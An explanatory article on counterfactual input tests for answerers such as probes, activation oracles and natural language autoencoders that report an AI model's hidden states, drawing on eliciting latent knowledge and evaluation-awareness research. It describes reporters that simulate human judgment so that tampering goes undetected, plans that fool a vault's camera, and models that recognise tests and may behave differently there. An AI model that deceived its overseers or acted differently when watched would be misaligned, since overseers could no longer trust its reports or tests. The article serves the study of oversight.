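# Counterfactual input tests for answers about a model's hidden variables

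## What is a question about a model's hidden variables, and why is there no answer key?

A counterfactual input test checks systems that answer questions about what an AI model represents internally. The tester edits the model's input in a way that should either change some fact inside the model or leave it alone, then checks whether the answers change or stay the same as expected. The test is useful because such questions usually have no answer key. A neural network turns input into output by computing long vectors of numbers, called activations, layer by layer, and nobody has a table of what each number means.

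*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) is the best-known statement of the problem. It comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a group that works on the theory of AI safety, and describes an imaginary building, the SmartVault, which protects a diamond. The vault has cameras and many actuators, which can work together in ways too complicated for a person to follow. A model that ARC calls the predictor takes in the camera's footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the video the camera will record if the vault takes those actions. People judge whether predicted videos look good, another model learns to imitate their judgments, and a search procedure picks the actions whose predicted video scores best.

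The search may pick a plan in which the diamond leaves the building but the camera still shows a diamond, so the predicted video looks perfect. The predictor could hardly forecast that video correctly without representing the camera tampering somewhere in its computation, because the picture no longer depends on what is in the room. ARC therefore adds a second system, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the answer is no, the operators can reject the plan without understanding how the theft would have worked.

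In this example, the predictor is the target model, the model whose internal state the question is about. The reporter is the answerer, a term for any system that answers such questions. A hidden variable is something the target model represents or computes that is not stated in its input or output. Its value on a particular input is the hidden fact. A variable can be hidden from the person asking even when that person can see the raw data. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a drone that streams its laser range measurements to its operator. The operator receives every measurement but still cannot tell the shape of the objects around the drone, while the model on board may be able to.

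Christiano and colleagues give criteria for clear cases of what counts as a model's knowledge of a fact, but no formal definition. The model's computation should contain a feature that reliably correlates with the fact, and that correlation should improve the model's predictions. On the input in question, the model's output should also fit the actual state of affairs much better than the opposite one. A predictor that forecasts a diamond on screen because the plan puts a convincing fake on the pedestal meets all of these criteria.

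### Facts about the world and facts about the model

The question about the diamond concerns the world as the target model represents it. ARC asks only about concrete things outside the model, not about what a model is trying to do or whether it is lying. In principle, somebody could open the vault and see where the diamond is, but that would not quite settle what the target model represents, since the model can be wrong.

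Friedl and colleagues separate truthful answers from honest ones for this reason. A truthful answer gives the actual value of a variable, while an honest answer gives the value the model considers most probable given what it has observed. In their example, a model reads reports of temperature, rainfall and wind and must say whether the sun was shining, and its honest best guess may be false. They prove that honest and truthful answers coincide once a model is capable enough and has enough information to guess correctly. Looking inside the vault is therefore a fair substitute for an answer key when the model is a very strong predictor, but a weak predictor may give a false answer while accurately reporting what it believes.

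A question can also concern the model's own state, for instance whether it believes that it is in a test. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. It matters because a model that spots a test may behave differently there than in ordinary use, which would make the test a poor guide. Here there is no vault to open, and Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, explain why the obvious substitutes fail:

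- Asking the model changes its input. The question brings up the subject of testing, so the reply does not show what the model had recognised while it was working on the original prompt.
- The source of a prompt shows where it came from, and the model may have taken it for something else. A benchmark item that the model treats as an everyday request still carries the label "evaluation", and a real user may be trying out tricks to get past the model's safety training.
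- The model's written reasoning reveals only the suspicions that it writes down.

These measures can move in opposite directions. Donnelly and colleagues cite a UK AI Security Institute comparison of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and its successor, Opus 4.6. When the institute asked after an interaction, the rate at which the model identified evaluations rose from 12.5% to 45.5% between the two versions. The rate at which it mentioned, unprompted, that it was in an evaluation fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Neither rate measures how often the model recognised the test while taking it, which is what a tester wants to know.

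### Probes, activation oracles and natural language autoencoders

A probe is a small classifier that reads one property from a model's activations. It takes the activation vector *h* from a chosen layer and position in the text and outputs a score, often a probability of the form σ(*w*·*h* + *b*). Training on labelled examples sets the vector *w* and the number *b*, and the function σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) uses a probe of this form for facts about the world, fitting it to activations at the end of 1,600 statements and taking the output as a measure of what a model treats as real. For evaluation awareness, *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) uses a simpler method. It subtracts the average activation in deployment contexts from the average in testing contexts and measures along the resulting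 direction. One of the testing prompts includes an explicit question about whether the model is aware of being evaluated. The label therefore reflects the content of the prompt, and the tester has to assume that the same direction appears when a model infers unprompted that it is being tested.

An activation oracle is a language model that takes in another model's activations and answers questions about them in plain language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, add the target model's activations to the oracle's own at placeholder positions in its prompt, beside a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" They trained their oracles on about a million examples, which include questions about the instructions in the target model's system prompt, yes-or-no questions about a text, and tasks that require predicting the words just before or after the point where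 the activations arose. The right answers come from the surrounding text, not from an independent record of the target model's state. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, points out that a probe must be trained again for every new property, while an oracle needs only a new question. It also warns that the oracle may make inferences that the target model did not make. For example, a target model may represent several clues about a user without representing that the user is Irish, and an oracle could combine the clues and report that conclusion. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes another confound, in which an oracle reconstructs the input text from the activations and answers from that text alone.

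A natural language autoencoder is a pair of language models, an activation verbalizer and an activation reconstructor (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). The verbalizer takes a single activation *h* and writes a text about it. The reconstructor receives only that text and outputs a vector *ĥ*. Both models are first trained on summaries of the text leading up to each activation, then trained to reduce the squared distance ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖², averaged over activations from a large body of text. Training on the summaries alone typically lets the reconstructor account for 30 to 40% of the variance in the activations, and further training raises this to 60 to 80%. The verbalizer does not receive a question, so the tester reads its text and checks whether it mentions, say, a safety evaluation.

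Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) attributes this design to the lack of an answer key. Nobody knows what an activation encodes, so the design uses good reconstruction as a substitute for a correct explanation. However, the objective does not require the text to describe the activation truthfully, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the explanations regularly mention details that the input does not contain. A reader can catch those errors by checking the input, but an invented claim about what the model believes is much harder to catch.

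Donnelly and colleagues tried to create the missing answer key. They trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to put the sign § in its final answer whenever it recognises an evaluation, and to keep both the sign and any talk of evaluation out of its reasoning. When the system prompt told the model that it was not under evaluation, the sign appeared in fewer than 1% of answers on every dataset they tried, so the model responds to the idea of evaluation and not just to the format of the question. They then tested how well probes and activation oracles could predict from earlier activations whether the sign would appear. Just before the model began to reason, the best of ten probes reached a median score of 0.66 over four benchmarks, and the best way of querying the oracle reached 0.63, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

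Those results are poor, but the sign is only a partial answer key, which limits how much they count against the answerers. The sign tends to appear on the exam-style questions that the original model also remarks on. It is not associated with suspicion about the intent behind a request, which is the form that awareness more often takes in safety tests. A model in ordinary use prints no such sign.

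### The direct translator and the human simulator

Answerers could be scored on inputs where the hidden fact is obvious enough for people to label, but Christiano and colleagues object that two quite different reporters would do equally well on them. In the SmartVault, these inputs would be simple break-ins that anyone can follow on the video, including clumsy attempts to cover the camera. Christiano and colleagues do find it plausible at first sight that a reporter trained on such cases would go on to answer hard questions honestly, because the predictor already represents what is happening and the reporter need only put it into words.

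The direct translator reports what the target model represents as true. Suppose the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, while people think in terms of "inside the vault", "in the robber's pack" or "out of the country". The direct translator looks up where the predictor has placed the diamond and converts the coordinates into the matching phrase. The human simulator takes only the visible evidence from the predictor, namely the first part of the video, the actions and the predicted rest of the video. It then works out what a person would conclude from that evidence and gives that answer.

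Let *s* be the internal state of the predictor on some input, *t*(*s*) the answer according to that state, *e*(*s*) the evidence a person would see, and *j*(*e*) the judgment a person would form on evidence *e*. The direct translator answers *t*(*s*) and the human simulator answers *j*(*e*(*s*)). People can give correct labels only where their judgment matches what happened. If the predictor is also right about those cases, *j*(*e*(*s*)) = *t*(*s*) on every labelled example, so both reporters give the same answers on the training set and get the same score. They differ only where a person would be fooled, and a person cannot label those cases correctly.

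Training might still favour the direct translator, but this isn't guaranteed. Christiano and colleagues work through a case in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. The predictor tracks every cell, while people see only the number of live cells in large blocks, from which they infer familiar moving objects. To locate an object, the direct translator has to match its whole pattern cell by cell, so its work grows in proportion to the pattern's size. The human simulator needs only the rough rules by which people expect objects to move, and those grow more slowly. When the patterns are large enough, the human simulator is simpler and faster, and training that favours simple solutions could well find it.

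Mistakes in the labels make things worse, since the human simulator reproduces them and the direct translator does not. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that a model can learn to predict, every model that does as well as possible on the training objective simulates the evaluator. They also prove that if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce the simulator, provided the method doesn't favor any one of the models that perform equally well. The word "impossibility" in their title is stronger than this second result, which means that an honest model isn't guaranteed, not that a dishonest one is likely. The result also doesn't rule out methods that select models on something other than their answers. Labels from better-informed people may not solve the problem either, since ARC argues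 that a model simulating those people could match their labels too.

For questions about evaluation awareness, a human simulator would be an answerer that uses the prompt to predict whether a person would think it was a test. On obvious benchmark questions and everyday chat, it would give the same answers as an answerer that reads the model's state, so a high score on such prompts would not show which of the two the tester has.

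The difference does appear when the tester compares answers across inputs. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a review of the proposals it received for solving the problem, compares a world where the diamond is safe with one where it is gone and somebody has hacked the camera to show it in place. The predicted images are identical, so the human simulator says in both cases that the diamond is still on the pedestal, while the direct translator changes its answer to no. A changed answer doesn't prove that a reporter is honest, because a bad reporter could use the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories that fit the images. The answer has to change in the right direction, and the tester can only check that by already knowing in which world the diamond is gone.

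## How does a counterfactual input test work?

A tester who does not know the right answer for a given input may still know how the right answers for two inputs should relate. Suppose two plans for the SmartVault are identical except that a mechanical arm puts a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera in the first and on the wall beside the camera in the second. A sound answerer should report a blocked camera for the first plan and a clear view for the second. If two plans differ only in the colour of the floor, its answers should be the same for both. The tester makes many such comparisons and counts how often the two answers relate as they should.

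### The procedure

In an invented example set in a vault, the target model is the predictor. The tester wants to check an answerer that reports whether the predictor expects something to block the vault's camera.

1. State a question that has a definite answer on every input. Here it is "Does the target model expect something to block the camera?"
2. List the surface cues that usually accompany a yes. In ordinary footage of break-ins, whoever covers the camera tends to wear a mask, so the answerer may have learned to look for masks. The word "camera" in the plan is another candidate. For a question about evaluation awareness, the list would include the multiple-choice format of many benchmarks.
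3. Write fact-changing edits that leave the cues alone. One such edit moves the photograph from the lens to the wall. The plan keeps its length and still mentions the camera, and a masked man stays on screen.
4. Write fact-preserving edits, each of which changes a cue and leaves the fact alone. One takes the mask off the man while the photograph still goes in front of the lens.
5. Fix the expected answers before anyone queries the answerer. Yes must become no when the photograph moves, and yes must stay yes when the mask comes off. A tester who has already seen the answers can too easily decide that an awkward edit didn't really change the fact.
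6. Run the target model afresh on every version and record its activations at the same layer and at matching positions, for instance at the end of the plan.
7. Put the same question to the answerer for each version separately, then score the pair as a unit. A fact-changing pair is a success only if both answers are right, and a fact-preserving pair only if the answer stays the same.

With an activation oracle, the wording of the query can affect the answer. Donnelly and colleagues asked theirs "Does the model believe it is in evaluation or in deployment?" and then asked again with the two options swapped, because an oracle may be biased towards the option it read last. Besides the printed answer, they used the difference between the oracle's scores for "evaluation" and "deployment", averaged over the two orders. They repeated this with activations from a quarter, half and three quarters of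 the way through the network. The tester also has to choose how much of the text to cover, since Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on activations from single positions and from several positions together. It is best to settle these choices in advance too, because a tester who tries every layer and wording and reports the best result gives the answerer many chances to pass.

The expected answers are correct only if the edit changed the fact inside the target model as well as in the input. In *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning*, Xiao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied models that reason about images in vectors before they answer in words. They found that these vectors respond only weakly to image changes that alter the correct answer. An answerer that reported no change in such a case might be right, but the test would mark it wrong.

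### Why the test needs both kinds of edit

If a test used only fact-preserving edits or only fact-changing edits, an answerer with no information about the target model could get a perfect record. An answerer that always says yes passes every fact-preserving test and fails every fact-changing test, because its answer never changes. One that switches its answer after any edit will do so on every fact-changing pair, but it fails every fact-preserving test.

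Answers chosen by coin flip differ between the two members of a pair half the time. They therefore pass half of the fact-preserving tests, and would also pass half of the fact-changing tests if any change counted as a success. So the tester should require the stated change, which in the vault means a yes for the covered lens and a no for the clear one. A fair coin produces that combination a quarter of the time. A weighted coin does no better, because if it lands on yes with probability *q*, it gets both members right with probability *q*(1 − *q*), which is never more than a quarter.

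Scoring by pair also distinguishes answerers with the same ordinary accuracy. Johnson and Marasović (2023), in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, show how accuracy limits the number of fully correct pairs. If an answerer gets *a* of the 2*n* answers right in *n* pairs, the number of fully correct pairs is at least *a* − *n* (or zero, if that is negative) and at most *a*/2. With 100 pairs and 100 right answers, it can be anywhere from 0 to 50. On 100 fact-changing pairs, three answerers with an expected accuracy of 50% can get very different pair scores. A constant answerer gets 0 pairs, one that flips a coin gets about 25, and one that gets both answers right in half of the pairs and both wrong in the other half gets 50.

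A more accurate answerer will usually get more pairs right just by making fewer mistakes. Johnson and Marasović therefore also compare a pair score with what the same number of right answers would give if they fell at random. In one of their examples, a model with 130 of 200 answers right gets 45 pairs fully right, which equals or beats 93.0% of the possible arrangements. A model with 150 right answers gets 55 pairs, which equals or beats only 37.1%. The second model is better to use, but its right answers fall in the same pair slightly less often than expected by chance.

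The balance between the two kinds of edit also matters. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), models learn to predict whether an intervention on a network's activations will change its answer. The intervention copies activations from the run on one prompt, such as "Rome is the capital of", into the run on a paired prompt, such as "Paris is the capital of". This usually leaves the answer unchanged, so a model could score well by always predicting "no change". The dataset balances changed and unchanged cases to prevent this. A counterfactual input test that consisted mostly of fact-preserving pairs would have the same problem, unless the tester reported results for the two kinds separately.

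### A worked example

In a hypothetical test, the tester writes 100 vault scenarios, each in four versions. The versions combine a blocked or clear camera (the fact) with a masked or unmasked man (the cue). The tester runs two answerers, A and B, on all 400 inputs.

| Version | Right answer | A says yes | B says yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact and cue | yes | 96 | 95 |
| Fact only | yes | 92 | 12 |
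| Cue only | no | 8 | 90 |
| Neither | no | 5 | 6 |

Ordinary footage would mostly supply the versions where fact and cue agree, with both a mask and a blocked camera or with neither. On these, A gets 96 + 95 = 191 of 200 answers right, or 95.5%, and B gets 95 + 94 = 189, or 94.5%. A tester with only these items would have no good reason to prefer A.

In the other two versions, the fact and the cue disagree. A gets 92 + 92 = 184 of 200 right, or 92%. B gets 12 + 10 = 22 right, or 11%, far below the 50% expected from random guessing. B does this badly because it answers according to the mask, which always points to the wrong answer in these versions.

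The same counts give the size of each influence. The fact effect is the rise in yeses per 100 when the fact is present and the cue is unchanged. With the mask on, A goes from 8 to 96, a rise of 88. With the mask off, it goes from 5 to 92, a rise of 87, so the average is 87.5. For B, the rises are 95 − 90 = 5 and 12 − 6 = 6, which average 5.5.

The cue effect is the corresponding rise from adding the mask while the fact stays the same. For A, it is 96 − 92 = 4 with the camera blocked and 8 − 5 = 3 with the camera clear, an average of 3.5. For B, the differences are 95 − 12 = 83 and 90 − 6 = 84, an average of 83.5.

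With 100 scenarios, the smaller effects are uncertain. If all 400 answers were independent, the 95% margin of error would be about 4.7 points for A's effects and 5.4 for B's. A's cue effect of 3.5 points could then be due to chance, and B's fact effect of 5.5 points would only just exceed its margin. But each scenario has four answers, so the exact margins depend on how those answers are correlated.

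Two answerers can have the same average effects but make different errors. An answerer that says yes only when the man wears a mask and the camera is blocked has a fact effect of 100 points with the mask and 0 without, so the average is 50. Its cue effect also averages 50. An answerer that says yes when either one is present has the same two averages. The first would miss every blocked camera when the man has no mask, and the second would raise a false alarm whenever he wears a mask and the camera isn't blocked. A tester should therefore report all four counts along with the effects.

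Pair scores for the fact-changing edit support the same conclusion. With the mask on, A is right on 96 of the blocked versions and 92 of the clear ones, so it gets both right in 88 to 92 scenarios. B is right on 95 and 10, so it gets both right in only 5 to 10, compared with about 25 for random guessing. The exact figures depend on which scenarios contain the mistakes, so the tester has to keep the individual answers, not just the totals.

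### Noise, scores and significance

An answer can change even when nobody has edited the input. A probe gives almost the same output every time on a fixed text, but an activation oracle's wording may be partly random. If the activations come from the target model's own reply, that reply may also vary. The tester can measure the noise floor, which is how often the answer changes without an edit, by running the unedited inputs several times.

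In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured the floor, the rate at which repeated runs on identical input disagree, for AI agents that make clinical decisions. They gave their main model 16 invented patient cases ten times each, unchanged, and two runs on the same case disagreed about a decision 8.7% of the time. The rate was 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled substances. The prompt gave no criteria for that second decision, so part of the disagreement may come from a vague question. Across six models, the average rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, and neither size nor vendor predicted it, so a tester has to measure the floor for each system. Turning off random sampling removed all disagreement in three of the four models they ran on their own computer. With sampling off, runs of a model they used through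 an online service still disagreed in 2.3% of comparisons.

Bellibatlu and colleagues also derive how noise and a real effect combine. Let *p*₁ be the probability of a yes before an edit and *p*₂ the probability after it. The two answers differ with probability

*p*₁(1 − *p*₂) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₁) = ½[2*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + 2*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] + (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The part in square brackets is the sum of the two versions' noise floors, so the expected rate of change is the average of those floors plus the square of the effect. An edit that raises the probability of a yes by 10 percentage points therefore adds one percentage point to the rate of changed answers. This means the answerer may still be using the mask a little even if removing it changes the answer no more often than a plain rerun does.

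Rerunning the same prompt doesn't capture all of the irrelevant variation, because a model may react to any rewording. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of them. When they paraphrased one sentence without changing the gender, it changed its answer in 14.1%. They also reexamined an earlier study of medical advice, which covered 24 combinations of edit, question and model. In 14 of these, the edit had more effect than random sampling could explain, but in 12 of those 14 it had no clear effect beyond that of a paraphrase.

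This comparison is fair only if the paraphrase changes about as much text as the edit. On one question in the same data, answers changed 6% of the time when a paraphrase replaced 5% of the text and 14% of the time when it replaced 60%. To check that their comparison can detect a real effect, Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender and asked "Is this patient male?" The smaller of their two models changed its answer in 87% of cases, 84 percentage points more often than after a matched paraphrase. A paraphrase that accidentally alters the meaning raises the baseline and can hide a real effect. In the vault, moving the photograph should change answers far more often than a harmless rewording of similar length.

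#### Scores and yes-or-no answers

Most answerers compute a number before they give a yes or a no. If an edit lowers a probe's output from 0.95 to 0.85 and the threshold is 0.5, the answer remains yes, so a count of changed answers misses the shift. Yang and colleagues tested the model Qwen3-32B on short biographies of professors and nurses. When they changed a biography from male to female, the model's log-odds for "professor" fell by about half a unit, clear evidence of a gender effect. But the answer changed only 0.7 percentage points more often than after a paraphrase, because the scores were usually far from the threshold.

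Scores are therefore the better measure of whether an answerer responds to a fact or cue at all. For each item, Yang and colleagues compute how far the edit and the paraphrase each move the model's probabilities, then apply a paired *t*-test to the differences. Where they expect a shift in one direction, they use regression to estimate its size. Changed answers still matter if people will act on the yes or no. If an answerer's score drops slightly when the photograph is moved, but it still reports a blocked camera, it has responded to the fact but would mislead an operator.

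#### A paired test for yes-or-no answers

For yes-or-no answers, McNemar's test uses only the pairs in which the two answers differ. If the edit has no systematic effect, changes from yes to no should be as common as changes from no to yes. With the mask on, B's answer was yes for 95 blocked cameras and 90 clear ones. Suppose B's answer changed from yes to no in 8 scenarios when the photograph moved, and from no to yes in 3. Eleven tosses of a fair coin give a split at least this uneven about 23% of the time, so the difference could easily be due to chance. If A's answer changed from yes to no in 89 scenarios and from no to yes in 1, chance would be an extremely unlikely explanation.

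This test needs only one answer for each version, provided the scenarios are independent. It can miss an effect that runs in opposite directions in different scenarios, because the changes cancel out. For example, an answerer might treat a mask as a sign of tampering at night and of maintenance work by day. Counting the day and night scenarios separately would reveal this, but the tester would have to think of doing so.

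#### What a perfect record leaves open

An answerer that passes every pair may still have a sizeable failure rate. If it fails on a fraction *f* of such pairs, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent pairs is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives *f* ≈ 3/*n*, because ln 0.05 is close to −3. After 100 pairs without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 pairs without a failure.

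This rule holds only if the pairs are independent, and ten rewordings of one scenario may count for little more than one pair. Bellibatlu and colleagues made 4,320 comparisons on their main model, but all came from 16 patient cases, so they calculated their margins using the case as the unit. Sixteen independent cases without a failure would still be consistent with a failure rate as high as about 17%. The limit also applies only to inputs like those in the test, so it would not cover a kind of tampering that none of the scenarios contained.

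### Where the method comes from

Software engineers had to test programs without knowing the correct output long before anyone questioned neural networks about their activations. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed a way to do this in *Metamorphic Testing*. One example is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a large network. It is hard to confirm that no shorter route exists, but if every link works in both directions, swapping the start and the destination should give the same distance. If the two distances differ, the tester knows the program has a bug without knowing the correct distance. Engineers call a way to tell right output from wrong an "oracle", but this term is unrelated to activation oracles.

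A metamorphic test is a rule about how outputs must be related when inputs are related in a particular way. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, collected 191 such rules from earlier work and ran 36 of them on three language models, in about 560,000 tests. Their datasets had known answers, so they could also identify errors that the rules missed. In about 27% of the tests, the outputs satisfied the rule although the model's answer to the original input was wrong. A model that makes the same mistake on both inputs passes any test that requires only matching answers.

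False alarms were common too. Cho and colleagues inspected 967 violations by hand and judged 62% to be real faults. The most common cause of false alarms was an edit that changed the input too much or too little, such as a simulated typo that turned "capital" into "apitpul". They also reran the 99,099 tests that had failed in the first run, so that each ran ten times in total, and only 28% failed every time. A single failure is therefore a reason to repeat the comparison before concluding that the answerer is at fault.

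Language researchers adopted similar methods because models were getting good scores from accidental patterns in their test data. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid people to reverse the verdicts of positive and negative film reviews without making unnecessary changes. The revisions mostly preserved features such as the film's genre, which had helped to predict the verdict in the original data. A small neural network trained on the original reviews got 79.3% of original test reviews right and 55.7% of the revised ones. When it was trained on both kinds, the figures were 81.7% and 92.0%.

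*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) describes a test in which experts made small edits to items in ten datasets that usually changed the correct answer. An original item and its edited versions form a contrast set, and a model gets credit for a set only if it answers every item correctly. On a reading test that involves arithmetic, a model's score fell from 79.9 on the original items to 54.2 on the edited ones, and it got 39.0% of the sets fully right.

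The grammar result from Gardner and colleagues shows most clearly why scoring by set is useful. The program had to decide which word a phrase belongs to. In "They demanded talks with great urgency", the last three words describe the demanding, while in "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the last four describe the talks. The program got both sentences right in 17.3% of pairs. Each sentence had two reasonable options, so random guessing would get 25%, and Gardner and colleagues conclude that the program almost always stuck to one choice whatever the phrase contained. On the film reviews, people scored 94.3% on the originals and 93.9% on the edited versions, so the edits were not simply harder to read.

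In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) combined both kinds of edit in one set of tools, CheckList. An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the answer, and a directional expectation test makes one that should move the answer in a stated direction or to a stated value. Neither test needs labelled data. Google's commercial sentiment-rating service failed 20.8% of tests that replaced one place name with another in tweets about airlines. When the researchers added a hostile sentence such as "You are lame", the service's rating became more positive in 34.6% of cases. They counted only rises of more than 0.1 as failures.

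In all of this work on language, a person could read the edited text and see whether the correct answer had changed. A person can't check a hidden fact by reading the text, so anyone testing an answerer has to justify the expected answers in some other way.

In *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?*, Miller, Chandra and Saligrama (2026) used the same kind of pairs to test AI systems that judge voice assistants, and found that the result can depend on how the question is posed. They used synthetic speech to render 189 remarks in two tones of voice each, for instance angry and sad, and had a language model write a suitable reply for each tone. The words are identical, so a judge that attends only to them cannot reliably pick the right reply. Gemini 3 Pro chose correctly 55.2% of the time when it heard one version, barely above the 50% expected by chance, and 84.3% of the time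 when it heard both and had to match them with the two replies. Hearing both versions makes it obvious that the difference lies in the voice, a hint that the judge would not have in ordinary use. An answerer that saw both versions of an edited input would get a similar hint, so its score could overstate how well it reads the target model on a single input.

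## Does the test catch answerers that follow surface cues?

Counterfactual edits have shown that some probes that looked almost perfect on ordinary data were following surface cues. The clearest case concerns probes for evaluation awareness, which are commonly trained to tell benchmark questions from ordinary chat messages. The two differ in layout as well as purpose. Benchmark questions often have lettered options or the fixed style of a school maths problem, which chat messages rarely have. A probe could therefore get nearly every training example right just by detecting the layout. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, built a dataset that varies layout and purpose separately.

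### The format-sensitivity study

Devbunova used the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The evaluation prompts came from three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions), ARC (school science) and GSM8K (maths word problems). The deployment prompts were opening messages from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. The median length was 248 characters for benchmark questions and 113 for user messages. To stop probes from relying on length, Devbunova sorted the benchmark questions into 30 length bands and drew the same number of user messages from each band, which gave 1,076 prompts of each kind. The probes were logistic regressions on the activations at the last position of the prompt, one for each of ten layers.

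The edits changed the style of the user messages and were meant to preserve their purpose. DeepSeek-V3, another language model, selected the messages that suited one of the three benchmarks and rewrote them in that benchmark's format. Its instructions were to preserve the original task and avoid explicitly mentioning evaluation. In a second version, it made the messages formal and academic but kept them as free-form requests. In a third, it changed both format and tone.

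The design also needed evaluation prompts in a casual format, so Devbunova took the first lines of conversations in MuTual, a test of reasoning about dialogue. Because these lines are not rewrites of the benchmark questions, only the changes of format and tone are strictly edits.

The standard probe was trained only on benchmark questions and casual user messages. Devbunova then trained a repaired probe on all four combinations of format and purpose. Both kinds of evaluation prompt were labelled "evaluation" and both kinds of user message were labelled "deployment", so a benchmark layout no longer predicted the label. The table shows how many prompts each probe classed as evaluation at layer 24. Devbunova gives a range for the last row, and no figures for the repaired probe on the academic-tone rewrites.

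| Prompts | Intended context | Standard probe | Repaired probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | evaluation | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines from MuTual | evaluation | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User messages, as written | deployment | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User messages in benchmark format | deployment | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| User messages in academic tone | deployment | about 0% | – |
| User messages in benchmark format and academic tone | deployment | 88–91% | – |

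The standard probe was right 99.4% of the time on the two kinds of prompt it was trained on, but its accuracy was 51%, about chance, when all four combinations were weighted equally. Academic tone alone had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to the layout rather than to formal language. The choice of layer also made little difference, with an error rate on user messages in benchmark format between 94.3% and 94.6% at every layer that Devbunova tabulates.

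We can calculate the same effect sizes here as in the vault example. For the standard probe, switching from casual to benchmark format raises the share of "evaluation" answers by about 97 percentage points on average, while switching from deployment to evaluation raises it by about 2. For the repaired probe, the increases are about 3 and 96 percentage points, respectively.

Careless rewrites can make a bad probe look better than it is. In the first version, DeepSeek-V3 had sometimes filled in an "Answer:" field or added parts of a solution, and the standard probe classed only 55–70% of those rewrites as evaluation. After Devbunova removed the leaked answers, the figure rose to 94–95%.

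#### Do other evaluation-awareness probes have the same problem?

Devbunova's result does not automatically apply to probes that learned from something other than benchmarks and chat. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* uses a probe built from contrasting prompts about testing and deployment. On one dataset, this probe scored 0.816, where 0.5 is chance, while a classifier that used only prompt length scored 0.584 and one that counted special characters scored 0.598. Neither cue alone explains the probe's score, but a probe could beat both classifiers by recognising multiple-choice questions. The paper also reports that the probe scored real users' maths questions as test-like when they resembled benchmark problems.

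Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, trained probes of this kind for ten Gemma models and ran them on Devbunova's dataset. Each model's best layer scored between 0.63 and 0.75, but the average over all layers was between 0.46 and 0.60. The first range is probably too high, because the best layers were chosen after the scores were known. These probes seem to depend less on format than Devbunova's standard probe, but they are also weak.

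### Does the repaired probe read the model's belief?

The repaired probe is clearly better at identifying where a prompt came from, but it is much less certain whether it detects what the model believes about the prompt. The evaluation behind the 7.2% figure was also easier than the one the standard probe failed, because Devbunova trained the repaired probe on 80% of the pooled data and tested it on the other 20%. Its training data therefore included examples of all four combinations, while the standard probe's included only two.

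Crossing format with purpose also removes only one cue. Every deployment prompt in the dataset started as a ShareGPT message, and DeepSeek-V3 was told to keep the message's content, so a probe could still do well by recognising the subjects people bring to ChatGPT. It could also use length, because Devbunova matched lengths only between the benchmark questions and the casual user messages, and the MuTual lines are shorter than both.

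Devbunova did run one test on unfamiliar prompts, giving both probes 920 harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections used to test whether models refuse. Both probes classed all of them as deployment. If the repaired probe had learned a general idea of evaluation, it was wrong on every prompt, since the requests exist only for testing. But if the model took them for requests from real users, the probe was right about the model. Donnelly and colleagues found something similar in the model they had trained to print a sign when it recognises a test. With a system prompt that made this habit more salient, the sign appeared in 99.7% of its answers to MMLU questions but only 5.0% of its answers to HarmBench requests.

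The MMLU figure raises a harder problem for the main result, because a model may treat a multiple-choice question as a test whoever sent it. If so, rewriting a user's message in benchmark format changes the model's belief, and "evaluation" becomes the correct answer. The standard probe's 94.5% would then be mostly accurate, and the repaired probe would be wrong about almost all of the same prompts.

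There is some direct evidence of this in the model Devbunova studied. Nayan and colleagues asked models to classify the prompts in Devbunova's dataset themselves. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct correctly classified more than 90% of the evaluation prompts in benchmark format but almost none of the user messages in that format. Its stated judgments followed the format, as the standard probe's output did. The best of the 32 model runs scored only 0.622 on the whole dataset.

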